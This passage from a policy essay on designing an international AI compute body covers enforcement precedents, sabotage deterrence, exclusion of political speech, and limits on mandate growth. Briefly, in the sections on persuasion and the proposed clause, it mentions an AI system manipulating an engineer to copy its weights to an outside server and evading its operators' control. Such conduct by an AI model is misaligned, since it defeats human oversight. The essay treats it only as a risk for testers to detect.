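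They suggest that an AI treaty should avoid the problem by making unusual compute activity trigger an inspection automatically. That is a good idea as long as detection leads only to an inspection, because it would also flag lawful clusters.

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, so the threat achieved a good deal. But the government kept some chemical weapons and went on using them. At first the OPCW's investigators could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint investigation with the UN found the government responsible for several attacks, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let it identify the attackers itself.

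The OPCW had therefore lacked a way to judge violations, and although its members supplied one by a vote that no single state could veto, it still lacked an effective way to punish them. It suspended Syria's rights in April 2021, but Russia protected its ally in the Security Council, and *Governing dual-use technologies* describes the matter as largely unresolved in 2024. An American missile strike in 2017 and joint American, British and French strikes in 2018 did not end the problem either. Inspectors got much better cooperation after rebels, with no involvement from any inspectorate, overthrew the government in December 2024.

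Without the OPCW, Syria might have secretly kept its whole chemical arsenal. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons, which are banned by a treaty that does not provide for inspections. Its programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, and Western governments learned its true scale only from defectors.

### Trade restrictions and public lists

A compute body that cannot punish violators would rely on its members to do so. Under jurisdictional certification and Belfield's chip agreement, for example, members would refuse to trade with violators or sell them chips. The threat works best against a state that depends on the others, as South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection in the 1970s. Most countries import all their advanced chips, so losing access would hurt them within a few years. The United States designs the leading chips, so it has little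 to fear. China already faces American export controls, so members could offer to lift those controls but not threaten to impose them.

Founders can also make penalties more likely by changing what happens when members disagree. In most institutions, nothing happens unless enough states vote for a penalty. The WTO and the 2015 agreement with Iran reversed this rule. Under the Iran agreement, any party could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to bring the sanctions back in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

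A compute treaty could make trade restrictions begin automatically when the body declared a breach, unless the members voted to stop them. The body would impose no penalty itself, but its ruling would trigger one. Governments that wanted a weak body might therefore try to control the ruling or insist that members approve it.

The Financial Action Task Force shows how much a body can achieve with just a published list. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has no treaty, no courts and no power to impose fines. It writes standards, and teams of experts from other countries assess how well each country applies them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" until they carry out an agreed plan. A few, including Iran and North Korea, are on a "black list", and the Task Force asks its members to take countermeasures against them.

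Banks apply much of the pressure on a listed country. They examine payments from it more closely, or stop handling them, because they fear trouble with their own regulators. The economists Kida and Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that grey-listing cuts capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates changed their laws and got off the list.

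A list of countries with poor control over their chips could work in much the same way. Chipmakers and cloud companies would hesitate to build there, and insurers might charge more. This would matter to countries that want to host data centres, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Even a body with a very narrow mandate could publish such a list, since it would only be giving an opinion.

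But North Korea has stayed on the black list for years without changing its behaviour. The Task Force has also been lenient with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Banks lose little business by avoiding a small country, but a chip company would lose much of its market if it avoided the United States or China.

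### Sabotage as a deterrent

If trade can't restrain the strongest states, the threat of sabotage might. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that this threat already exists. They expect that a state would act to stop a rival that was close to dominating the world through AI. It could spy on the project, corrupt the training run through a cyberattack, damage the power supply or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Since each side knows this, neither can expect a reckless bid for superintelligence to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

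"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments make the deterrent more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which response, and by building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also suggests that inspections could show a nervous rival that a project was harmless. A compute body with no power to punish could carry out these inspections. MIRI's draft agreement, which lets states attack data centres as a last resort, would write a similar threat into law.

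Unlike the penalties in the deterrence model, sabotage works mainly by stopping the project from succeeding. Suppose a finished superintelligence would be worth 10 to a state and an attempt costs 1. If sabotage stops nine attempts in ten, the state breaks even on average. If it stops only eight, an attempt is still worth making. Sabotage would therefore have to be very reliable to deter the state, unless the attempt also carried some other penalty. A state could also improve its odds by hiding the project, spreading it over many sites or putting it underground.

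The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in other ways. A nuclear strike is obvious, but no clear event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. A government might attack too early, because of a false alarm, or too late, after the model had been copied. If the victim could not tell sabotage from a technical fault, it might not realise that someone was trying to deter it. A strike on American or Chinese territory could also start a war between nuclear powers, so each might doubt that the other would attack.

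Good information from a neutral body would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but it would also show an attacker where to strike. A government might respond as Iran has. The Associated Press reports that Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and has insisted that the agency keep its findings confidential. A state that expected saboteurs to use inspection data would have good reason to give inspectors as little as possible.

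### Armed force in the body's own hands

None of the main proposals would give the body troops, and it is hard to find a case in which troops would have helped. Against a small state, the members' own forces are already strong enough. North Korea escaped punishment in the 1990s because governments feared a war and disagreed about sanctions, and an international force would have carried the same risk of war. Against the United States or China, the body would need forces that could defeat a nuclear power, which neither country would pay for or allow.

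An armed force could in principle make action more certain, because the body's director could order it to move without waiting for national parliaments. But states would be unlikely to pay for soldiers they could not hold back. They would keep a vote on each operation, as they have with every UN peacekeeping mission, and the old disagreements would recur there. Baruch ran into this problem in 1946, when he tried to remove the veto over punishment.

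An armed force would also make detection harder. Inspectors' findings could help the agency plan an attack, so a government that might one day be a target would treat every visit as reconnaissance. Companies would also worry about letting staff examine their cooling systems if the same organisation might later want to disable those systems. A compute body would therefore lose almost nothing from a ban on armed force, and the ban might help its inspectors get in. The clause should cover cyberattacks as well, because a body that hacked data centres would lose trust in the same way.

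### When a warning is enough

Sometimes the body only has to tell governments what is happening. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a threshold in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to limit the size of its runs, so the only violation would be to carry out a large run in secret.

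Such an agreement is easier to keep because a state gains less from secrecy than from a banned technology. If hiding a run were worth only 2 and the penalty were still 30, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that others act would have to exceed about 7% to deter cheating. The other side would also benefit from responding, since it could speed up its own work or strengthen its defences. For example, a state that knows its rival is training a model with strong hacking abilities can start repairing its networks before the model is finished.

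According to Daley, the two governments would accept this only if both expect development to continue and neither believes that a short lead would become permanent. Each must also expect to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise than it could gain by hiding its own runs. If a leading state thinks that a few months' advantage would settle the race for good, it has no reason to give its rival any notice. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that the United States led by about six months. That lead might or might not be enough to settle the race, and the two governments may disagree about whether it is.

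The information is useful only if governments get it in time to act, and a training run on enough chips can finish before they react. Daley writes that a system that catches a run only after the developer has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Declarations before a run and chips that report on their work during training can give governments earlier notice.

More monitoring may not resolve doubts about compliance, because it also exposes each side's secrets. A government that fears spying will share less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers depended partly on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the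 hardest to verify.

Even Daley's modest agreement would penalise violations in steps, such as tighter inspection and then the loss of access to the other side's market. The two states could impose these penalties themselves, so the body would only need the power to monitor the runs and report what it found.

A warning can also be enough when the violator is a company whose government wants to stop it, or a state that broke the rules by mistake. Governments can use a warning to prepare for a rival's better hacking tool, but nobody knows how to prepare for a superintelligence that its makers cannot control. If a government is determined to build one, a timely warning would help only if other states then stopped the project themselves, and the body could not make them do so.

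## Whether the body can stay out of what AI systems say

Proposals for both narrow and wide mandates, from OpenAI's 2023 statement to MIRI's draft, would not regulate the opinions AI systems express. A chatbot's views on abortion or Taiwan have almost no bearing on whether its makers can control it. Governments also have opposite reasons to want this exclusion. American officials do not want foreigners restricting speech that the US constitution protects, while Chinese officials want to keep restricting speech without foreign interference.

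Without the exclusion, the body could become a censor even if its founders never intended it. If it licensed training runs, a bloc of members could refuse a licence until the developer changed how its model described a disputed border. Monitoring carries some of the same danger, because network taps in a data centre that serves customers would copy the questions people ask chatbots. A government with staff among the inspectors could use those copies to look for dissidents. If a government left the body over a chatbot's politics, its data centres would also no longer be inspected.

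### American, Chinese and European rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (Calvert, 2026) treats that ruling as a strong barrier against weaker protection for new media. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that what an AI system produces is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government choose the system's answers.

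American courts are still working out how far this protection goes. In 2026, Minnesota passed a law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. The state can seek up to $500,000 from a company each time it lets someone use such a tool. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that a federal appeals court may use the case to settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. In *strict scrutiny*, Masnick and Gellis's collection of posts on the site Techdirt, a writer who thinks people should shun these apps still argues that the law is far too broad.

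A treaty would still be subject to the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. When the United States ratified the main UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, it refused to accept any duty to restrict free speech under the article that bans war propaganda and incitement to hatred.

China regulates political content directly. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must also carry labels. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year. In one campaign, the authorities removed 5.61 million items and acted against more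 than 49,000 accounts, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The targets included false information, vulgar content and impersonation of real people, but Xinhua's totals do not separate frauds from political criticism. Chatbot companies such as Alibaba and Baidu tightened their review of training data and output.

The European Union protects free expression but accepts limits that are proportionate to a serious harm. Its ban on nudification, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Companies must also mark AI-generated output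 in a machine-readable form. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban interferes with freedom of expression but is justified by its narrow scope, which excludes cartoons and images made with consent.

China and the EU both require labels on AI-generated content, and China, the EU and the United States all restrict some sexual images. But an international rule on political speech would conflict with either Chinese or US law, because China forbids some political speech that the United States protects.

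### ICANN's bylaws

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the internet's addresses. It can pressure websites because it holds contracts with the registries, the companies that run domain endings such as .org. *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture* describes how ICANN added content provisions to its contracts for new endings at governments' request, outside its normal policy-making process.

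In 2016, when the US government gave up its supervisory role, ICANN adopted bylaws that restrict it to a technical mission. Under section 1.1(c) of the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), it may not regulate ("impose rules and restrictions on") services that use the internet's names and numbers, or the content they carry, outside that mission. Under the next section, ICANN may still consider what domain names mean as words and enforce agreements that serve its mission. Nobody can use the new limits to challenge contracts that were in force on 1 October 2016, so the content provisions in those contracts survived.

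ICANN faced a hard case in 2024, when some people in its policy process wanted registries to be able to promise limits on content and have ICANN enforce those promises. The registry for a domain ending meant for children, for example, might promise to keep out pornography. Supporters argued that ICANN would not be regulating content if an independent monitor judged each case. The board disagreed, because ICANN would still punish any registry that broke its promise. Fourteen directors voted to keep all such promises out of the new contracts and one abstained, according to ICANN's *Preliminary Report* (2024).

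The clause therefore restrained ICANN even where the companies had agreed to the limits, partly because ICANN feared a legal challenge. An independent panel can review whether ICANN has exceeded its mission, and a group of non-commercial users had raised the possibility of legal action. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN*, reports a director's warning that if the panel struck down one promise, all the others could fall too. Registries can still make the same promises outside their contracts, but ICANN will not enforce them.

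The board also found the bylaws unclear. They forbid content regulation "outside the express scope" of ICANN's mission, and some people read this as permitting content rules that serve the mission. The board chose a narrow reading. A compute body with a mission to make AI safe would be more tempted to choose a broad reading, because someone can present almost any rule about AI output as a safety rule.

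### The 2012 telecommunication treaty

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the *International Telecommunication Regulations*, a 1988 treaty on telephone and data networks. Negotiators added this sentence to the first article: "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications." Of the 144 delegations that could vote, 89 signed the revised treaty. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union.

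Fidler (2013), in *Internet Governance and International Law*, explains why the sentence failed to reassure them. Elsewhere the treaty called on states to keep networks secure and to act against spam. China and Russia define information security to include threats from content, such as material that undermines political stability, so a government could censor its critics and claim to be carrying out the security article. States also promised in the treaty to respect human rights, which include freedom of expression, so it was hard to argue that the treaty had nothing to do with content.

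In *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT* (2012), Kramer, the head of the American delegation, called spam a form of content and said that regulating it "inevitably opens the door" to regulating political speech. That overstates the point, because a rule can define spam by the number of messages and the lack of consent, without anyone judging their content. But the treaty contained no such definition.

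A better content clause might not have won the American signature. Kramer listed several other objections, including a resolution on internet governance and the possibility that the treaty covered private networks, and said that any one of them would have been enough reason not to sign. Trust had also broken down. Strickling (2012), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Strickling*, complained that the ITU had promised to decide by consensus and to leave internet issues out of the treaty, and had done neither. The chairman had shown the final text to about twenty countries a day before everyone else saw it.

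Some observers thought the fears were exaggerated. The internet scholar Milton Mueller called them "ITU-phobia", and Kramer himself saw few near-term risks in the treaty. Governments could already censor the internet at home. The refusals show that a general disclaimer will not satisfy governments that think other articles could allow censorship, but they do not prove that the treaty would have increased it. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 had advised negotiators beforehand to remove all references to spam and cybersecurity.

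The wording was also weaker than ICANN's, because it only described what the treaty covered, whereas ICANN's bylaws forbid ICANN to act. A compute treaty with a vague article on "misuse of AI" would have the same weakness as the spam article, even if another article excluded content from the treaty.

### Four cases at the boundary

A body concerned only with catastrophic risk still has to examine what models say. For example, evaluators might ask a model questions about making a nerve agent and have chemists judge whether the answers would help. They might also compare how far novices get with and without the model. The evaluators usually need to know what the model can do without its safeguards and what it does with them on. If the model fails, the usual remedy is to train it to refuse such requests.

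The body can do all this without judging opinions if it looks at how output causes harm. A recipe for a nerve agent works whatever the reader believes, but propaganda has to persuade people. The body could therefore act on output that gives people or AI systems the practical means to cause a catastrophe, and leave alone output that can cause harm only by persuading its audience. The size of the harm has to be a separate condition, because many harms caused by practical means are far from catastrophic.

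| Case | How the harm happens | Could the body act? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | Someone follows them and builds a weapon | Yes, for weapons capable of mass casualties |
| Automated hacking | The system breaks into computers or damages them | Yes, if attacks could disable essential services |
| Political persuasion | People accept a message | No, unless a model manipulates people to escape control |
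| Sexual images of real people | The image violates the person it depicts | No; the harm is severe but not catastrophic |

**Weapons instructions** are the clearest case for giving the body power over some of what AI systems say, though it should not cover all such instructions. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and disputes OpenAI's free-speech defence. A body limited to catastrophes should leave that claim to the courts. It is uncertain how far American law lets the government restrict information about even the worst weapons. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared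 elsewhere.

The body could reduce the conflict by setting the result a model must achieve and letting developers choose the method. Developers might remove dangerous papers from the training data, check the identity of biologists who want full access, or train the model to refuse. Refusing too broadly would still amount to censorship of science. If users asked a billion lawful chemistry questions, a filter that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would block a million of them.

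**Automated hacking** looks less like speech, because an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network is acting, even though it does so by producing text. Computer code has some protection in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment covers source code. A rule about what an agent does to other people's computers avoids most of that problem. The greater danger is that the treaty could define an attack as broadly as China and Russia define threats to information security. It should define an attack as unauthorised access to computers or damage to them, so that no government can count an unwelcome article as one. Security firms also need models that can find weaknesses, so the body should regulate access to these models and their safeguards instead of banning them.

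**Political persuasion** should stay outside the body's powers. To regulate it, officials would have to separate manipulation from honest argument, and governments would be tempted to call their opponents' arguments manipulation. Evaluators could avoid that judgement by measuring how far a model shifts people's opinions on randomly chosen subjects, but a high score would not mean the model was dangerous, since a good teacher would also score well. Any limit on persuasiveness would also restrict true arguments along with false ones.

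The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. A compute body could adopt a small part of that category, such as a model persuading an engineer to copy its weights to an outside server. The danger in that case comes from the escape, and testers can look for such behaviour without taking a position on any political question.

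**Sexual images of real people** cause grave harm to their victims. Rules against them need not depend on anyone's opinions, so they would pass a test of political neutrality, but they would fail the requirement that the harm be catastrophic. A compute body would also have little leverage, because nudification apps can run on small, freely downloadable image models that fall far below any threshold under discussion.

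The EU ban is nevertheless a useful model for drafting safety rules. Companies may still develop the technical ability to make images, but they may not release a system that is intended for nudification, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly allows it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Minnesota's law, by contrast, can penalise a company however careful it was. A rule on weapons instructions could use the EU structure, with tighter controls before release for models whose theft would be dangerous.

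### The harms left outside

The main objection is that some excluded harms might be enormous. Suppose 50 million voters discuss an election with chatbots, and this leads one in a hundred to switch from one candidate to the other. The margin would move by a million votes, enough to decide many national elections. A government or company that repeatedly swayed elections this way could entrench itself in power, and a body limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control would have no authority to intervene.

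Supporters of the exclusion reply that national law and separate treaties can cover such harms. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime is a good precedent. It deals with hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse material. Negotiators could not agree on racist and xenophobic material, partly because of concerns about free speech, so they put it in a separate protocol in 2003. The United States ratified the convention without joining the protocol. If the two had been one treaty, the dispute over speech might have kept the United States out of the cooperation on hacking.

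But national law can be slow to work. A day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the Union, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, and a compute body could hardly have removed the sites faster. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that a harm is under control because a law forbids it.

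The reply is weakest when the manipulator is a government. Its own laws will not stop it, and it can refuse to join a separate treaty. But that government would probably have a vote in the compute body, and if the body had authority over persuasion, the government would have a new way to silence critics abroad. Countries that fear foreign manipulation would do better to require political accounts to disclose who runs them and to protect independent media.

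### A possible clause

The founders could borrow ICANN's direct prohibition and add the definitions that the 2012 treaty lacked:

> The body shall not regulate or restrict the views, information or creative works that AI systems express, or make any licence, inspection or benefit depend on them. As the only exceptions, it may set tests and safeguards for technical assistance with weapons capable of mass casualties, unauthorised access or damage to computer systems, and attempts by an AI system to evade its operators' control. These shall apply whatever viewpoint an output expresses. No member may rely on this treaty to justify any other restriction on expression.

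The phrase "technical assistance" is meant to stop a government from arguing that hostile propaganda counts as help with weapons because it helps to cause wars. "Operators' control" makes it harder to claim that a chatbot has escaped control when it criticises a ruling party, though a state-owned operator could still try. The last sentence is meant to stop governments from using the treaty as legal cover for censorship, but it cannot stop them from censoring under their own laws.

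If the body read the clause as strictly as ICANN's board read the bylaws, it could not enforce a developer's voluntary promise to keep a model suitable for children. It might also have to stay out of setting a common format for marking AI-generated images, though the founders could give that work to existing standards organisations. If AI creates a catastrophic danger that nobody foresaw, the list of permitted subjects may not cover it, and members would then have to amend the treaty while the danger grew. A general power to address "other serious risks" would solve that problem, but it would also let the body act on disinformation.

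Somebody must also decide what the words mean. If a majority of member states decided, they could call a political filter a safeguard against weapons and approve it. An independent panel would be a better judge, provided that developers and users, and not only governments, could bring complaints to it. The people whose speech the body restricted might have no government willing to complain for them.

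## Whether written limits on a mandate hold

Some governments fear that a compute body that starts with a register will end up licensing training runs, whatever its founding text says. Others fear that the written limits will leave the body unable to act when AI becomes more dangerous than the body's founders expected. Which fear is justified depends on how courts treat powers that the text does not mention, who reviews the body's actions, and how fast members can change the text.

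### Conferred and implied powers

States have general authority to act, but an international body has only the powers that states give it. Lawyers call this limit the principle of speciality. Courts also accept implied powers, however, because no founding text can list every power a body will need.

The leading case on unwritten powers is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). It arose after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a responsible state for the harm to its agents as well as for its own losses. The UN Charter does not expressly allow claims for the victims, but the Court held that the UN could make them. The judges reasoned that the UN has to send people on dangerous missions,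 and that agents who relied on their own governments for protection might lose their independence. The UN therefore had to be able to protect them itself. Under the Court's test, a body has an unwritten power if that power is "essential to the performance of its duties".

The World Health Organization (WHO) failed a similar test. In 1993 it asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health. The Court declined to answer by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. The Court's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) explains that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that those effects are the same whether or not the attack was legal, so the WHO could do its job without an answer. The Court was not persuaded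 by the clause in the WHO's constitution that lets it take "all necessary action" to attain its objective. The WHO's members had approved the request by the required majority, but a valid vote could not give the organization a power it lacked.

The two opinions suggest how a court might read a compute treaty. A treaty might require the body to verify that no training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but not specify how. The body could then probably claim an implied right to see cloud companies' usage records, because it could hardly verify anything without them. It could not easily claim a right to switch off chips, because it can detect a breach without stopping it. If the treaty required the body to "prevent" such runs, its claim to that right would be much stronger. Founders who want a narrow body should therefore define its purpose as carefully as its powers.

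Practice can also give a body powers that its founding text does not mention. Under the usual rules for interpreting treaties, courts take account of later conduct that shows the members agree on what a text means. The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping forces, but in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) the Court treated the cost of two such missions as a UN expense, although France and the Soviet Union had refused to pay. If members of a compute body let it issue informal approvals for ten years, a court might conclude that they had accepted its power to issue licences.

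An international body can argue that it needs a power its treaty doesn't mention, but a clause excluding that power makes the argument much harder. Need is then not enough, and the members have to amend the treaty. The 1996 opinion quotes an earlier ruling that the commission in charge of navigation on the Danube could exercise its functions in full, except where its statute restricted them. Someone must still decide what an exclusion covers. For example, a ban on controlling private compute might or might not stop the body from issuing warnings that national regulators must obey.

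### Interpol's ban on politics

Interpol, which helps the police of 196 countries work together, is "strictly forbidden" by Article 3 of its constitution to undertake political, military, religious or racial activities. The ban matters most for red notices, which are requests to police around the world to find and provisionally arrest a person.

The ban sometimes works as intended. Bosnian officials sought a red notice for Milorad Dodik, a Bosnian Serb leader accused of attacking the constitutional order. Interpol refused under Article 3, according to a statement from the Serbian interior minister's office quoted in Red Notice Law Journal's *Bosnia, INTERPOL, and Politically Motivated Red Notices* (2026).

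Other political requests get through. In January 2026 the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol files. According to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, a special unit at Interpol identified 2,462 requests that broke the organisation's rules in 2024. At least 322 people who complained that year had their files removed. Interpol's complaints commission also reviewed 194 files linked to Russia and found that nearly half did not meet the organisation's standards.

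These numbers do not measure the rate of abuse. People who suspect a political motive are more likely to complain, while people who do not know about a notice or cannot afford a lawyer are missing from the complaints. Russia had 4,817 active red notices in September 2024, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*. Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026) reports that admissible requests to the commission rose from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024.

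Governments get round Interpol's ban on political cases by describing them as ordinary crimes. Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024) explains that the organisation does not weigh evidence or judge guilt, so its staff may be unable to recognise an invented fraud charge. In one case, instead of seeking a red notice, Belarus reported an opposition figure's car as stolen, and police stopped her at the border between Albania and Greece. After the invasion of Ukraine, Interpol required its headquarters to approve every Russian notice, but it has recently eased these controls, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*.

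Members could misuse a compute body without changing its mandate. A government might report a foreign competitor's lawful data centre as a suspected secret cluster so that inspectors would disrupt its work or learn its secrets. An exclusion clause alone would not prevent this. The body would also need staff to check each accusation before it acts, a complaints procedure for companies, and penalties for members that repeatedly make false reports.

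### The Pandemic Agreement and its critics

The drafters of the 2025 WHO Pandemic Agreement tried to use an exclusion clause to calm fears about sovereignty.

Article 22 of the agreement, as published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), gives the WHO's secretariat no authority to change national laws or to make countries ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. A separate mechanism to help members carry out the agreement must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations.

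The agreement passed by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, but the clause did not win over its main critics. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025) reports that Russia abstained and raised concerns about sovereignty. The United States did not vote, and its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said it would not take part. Poland abstained because it wanted a domestic review first, and Iran because it wanted stronger commitments on access to medicines.

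Two months later the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, a separate set of WHO rules. The US health department (HHS) said in a press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), that the amended rules would let the WHO order lockdowns. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that it cannot do so, according to Channels TV's *Trump Pulls US From World Health Pandemic Reforms* (2025). The clause in the Pandemic Agreement could not settle this dispute because it applies only to that agreement. In a joint statement published by HHS, American officials also objected to the WHO's "undue influence" on health policy, an objection that a clause denying a body the power to give orders does not address.

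This is weak evidence against exclusion clauses in general. The United States had begun to leave the WHO four months before the vote, so perhaps no wording would have changed its position. Some of the 124 governments that voted in favour might have refused a text without the clause.

The clause restricts the secretariat but does not mention the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of member states, which can give the secretariat further functions. A compute treaty should avoid this gap, because if it restricted only the director and staff, its governing council might claim the powers they lacked.

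Limited powers did not bring the WHO Pandemic Agreement into force quickly either. Members must first finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and other benefits that result. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that they still disagreed about contracts with manufacturers, control of data and when companies must share benefits. In November they were still aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

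### How the IMF's conditions grew

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills. Its history gives more support than Interpol's to the fear that an international body's powers will grow. Its 1944 founding articles left unclear whether it could make loans depend on a borrower's policies. The United States, its largest contributor, wanted conditions, and the IMF began to develop them in the 1950s. Members did not add a basis for this practice to the articles until 1969.

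In 1979 the IMF tried to limit itself by adopting guidelines under which binding conditions would normally cover broad economic quantities, such as credit and government borrowing, and would go further only in exceptional cases. By the late 1990s the exceptions had become common. Indonesia's rescue programme during the Asian financial crisis, for example, included dismantling a clove monopoly and a plywood cartel. The IMF could argue that these arrangements damaged the economy, but few people in 1979 would have expected such specific conditions. After heavy criticism, the IMF adopted new guidelines in 2002 that called for fewer conditions.

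The IMF did not need a power to command borrowers, because they formally agreed to every loan condition. A compute body that handed out something valuable could expand its role in the same way. Under jurisdictional certification, for example, a state that lost its certificate would lose access to chips. The body could start by requiring licences for large training runs and later add rules on data protection, labour or energy use. To prevent this, the treaty should list every permitted condition and require an amendment to add another. An exception for "exceptional cases" would need an expiry date.

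### Guardrails, expiry dates and review

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for anyone who regulates compute. First, regulators should exclude small-scale AI computing and chips not meant for AI. The researchers estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Second, regulators should protect privacy, for example by checking the identity only of customers who buy large amounts of computing directly. Some future checks might reveal only whether a computation complied with the rules.

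The third guardrail would allow controls in advance only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and leave the rest to fines and lawsuits. Fourth, regulators should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, and be as ready to loosen rules as to tighten them. Fifth, the law should limit what regulators may control and what information they may demand, and provide safeguards such as public consultation, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors and judicial review.

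The first and fourth guardrails can conflict. As training becomes more efficient, an annual review will tend to lower the threshold, and the rules may eventually reach the small users whom the first guardrail protects. Sastry and colleagues accept that exempting small users will leave some dangerous capabilities outside compute rules. The founders could make that choice explicit by setting a floor, such as 10^24 FLOP, and requiring a treaty amendment to lower the threshold below it.

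Judicial review would also be harder to set up at the international level, because the International Court of Justice would not hear a company's complaint against the body. The treaty would have to create a tribunal, specify who may bring a case, and set a deadline for rulings. The Court took about four months to answer a question from the UN in 1949 but nearly three years to answer one from the WHO, which is longer than a company with an idle data centre could wait. The prospect of review can restrain a body before anyone brings a case, as it did when ICANN's board considered content rules.

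Expiry dates shift the burden onto those who want to keep a power. A single member can preserve a permanent power that can be removed only by consensus, whereas if 30 members must renew the power by a two-thirds vote, any 11 can end it. But an expiry date does not guarantee that members will reconsider. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Putting an expiry date on a whole compute treaty would also be risky, because a minority of members could shut down the register along with the powers they disliked. Putting expiry dates on only the strongest powers would be safer.

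High voting thresholds for amendments protect a narrow mandate from a temporary majority, but not from members who all agree to widen it. They also make it harder to respond to a new danger.

### How long amendments take

Treaty amendments usually take effect only after members adopt the new text and enough of them ratify it. Some treaties skip ratification for technical changes. For four changes, the table shows the time from adoption to entry into force and how much the compute needed for a fixed AI capability would fall in that time, at two of the rates used earlier.

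| Change | Time to take effect | Fall at threefold a year | Fall at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok nerve agents added to the OPCW's controlled list (2019) | 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| International Health Regulations amendments (2024) | 16 months | 4-fold | 20-fold |
| Larger UN Security Council (1963) | 20 months | 6-fold | 50-fold |
| IMF board reform (2010) | 5 years | 280-fold | Over 100,000-fold |

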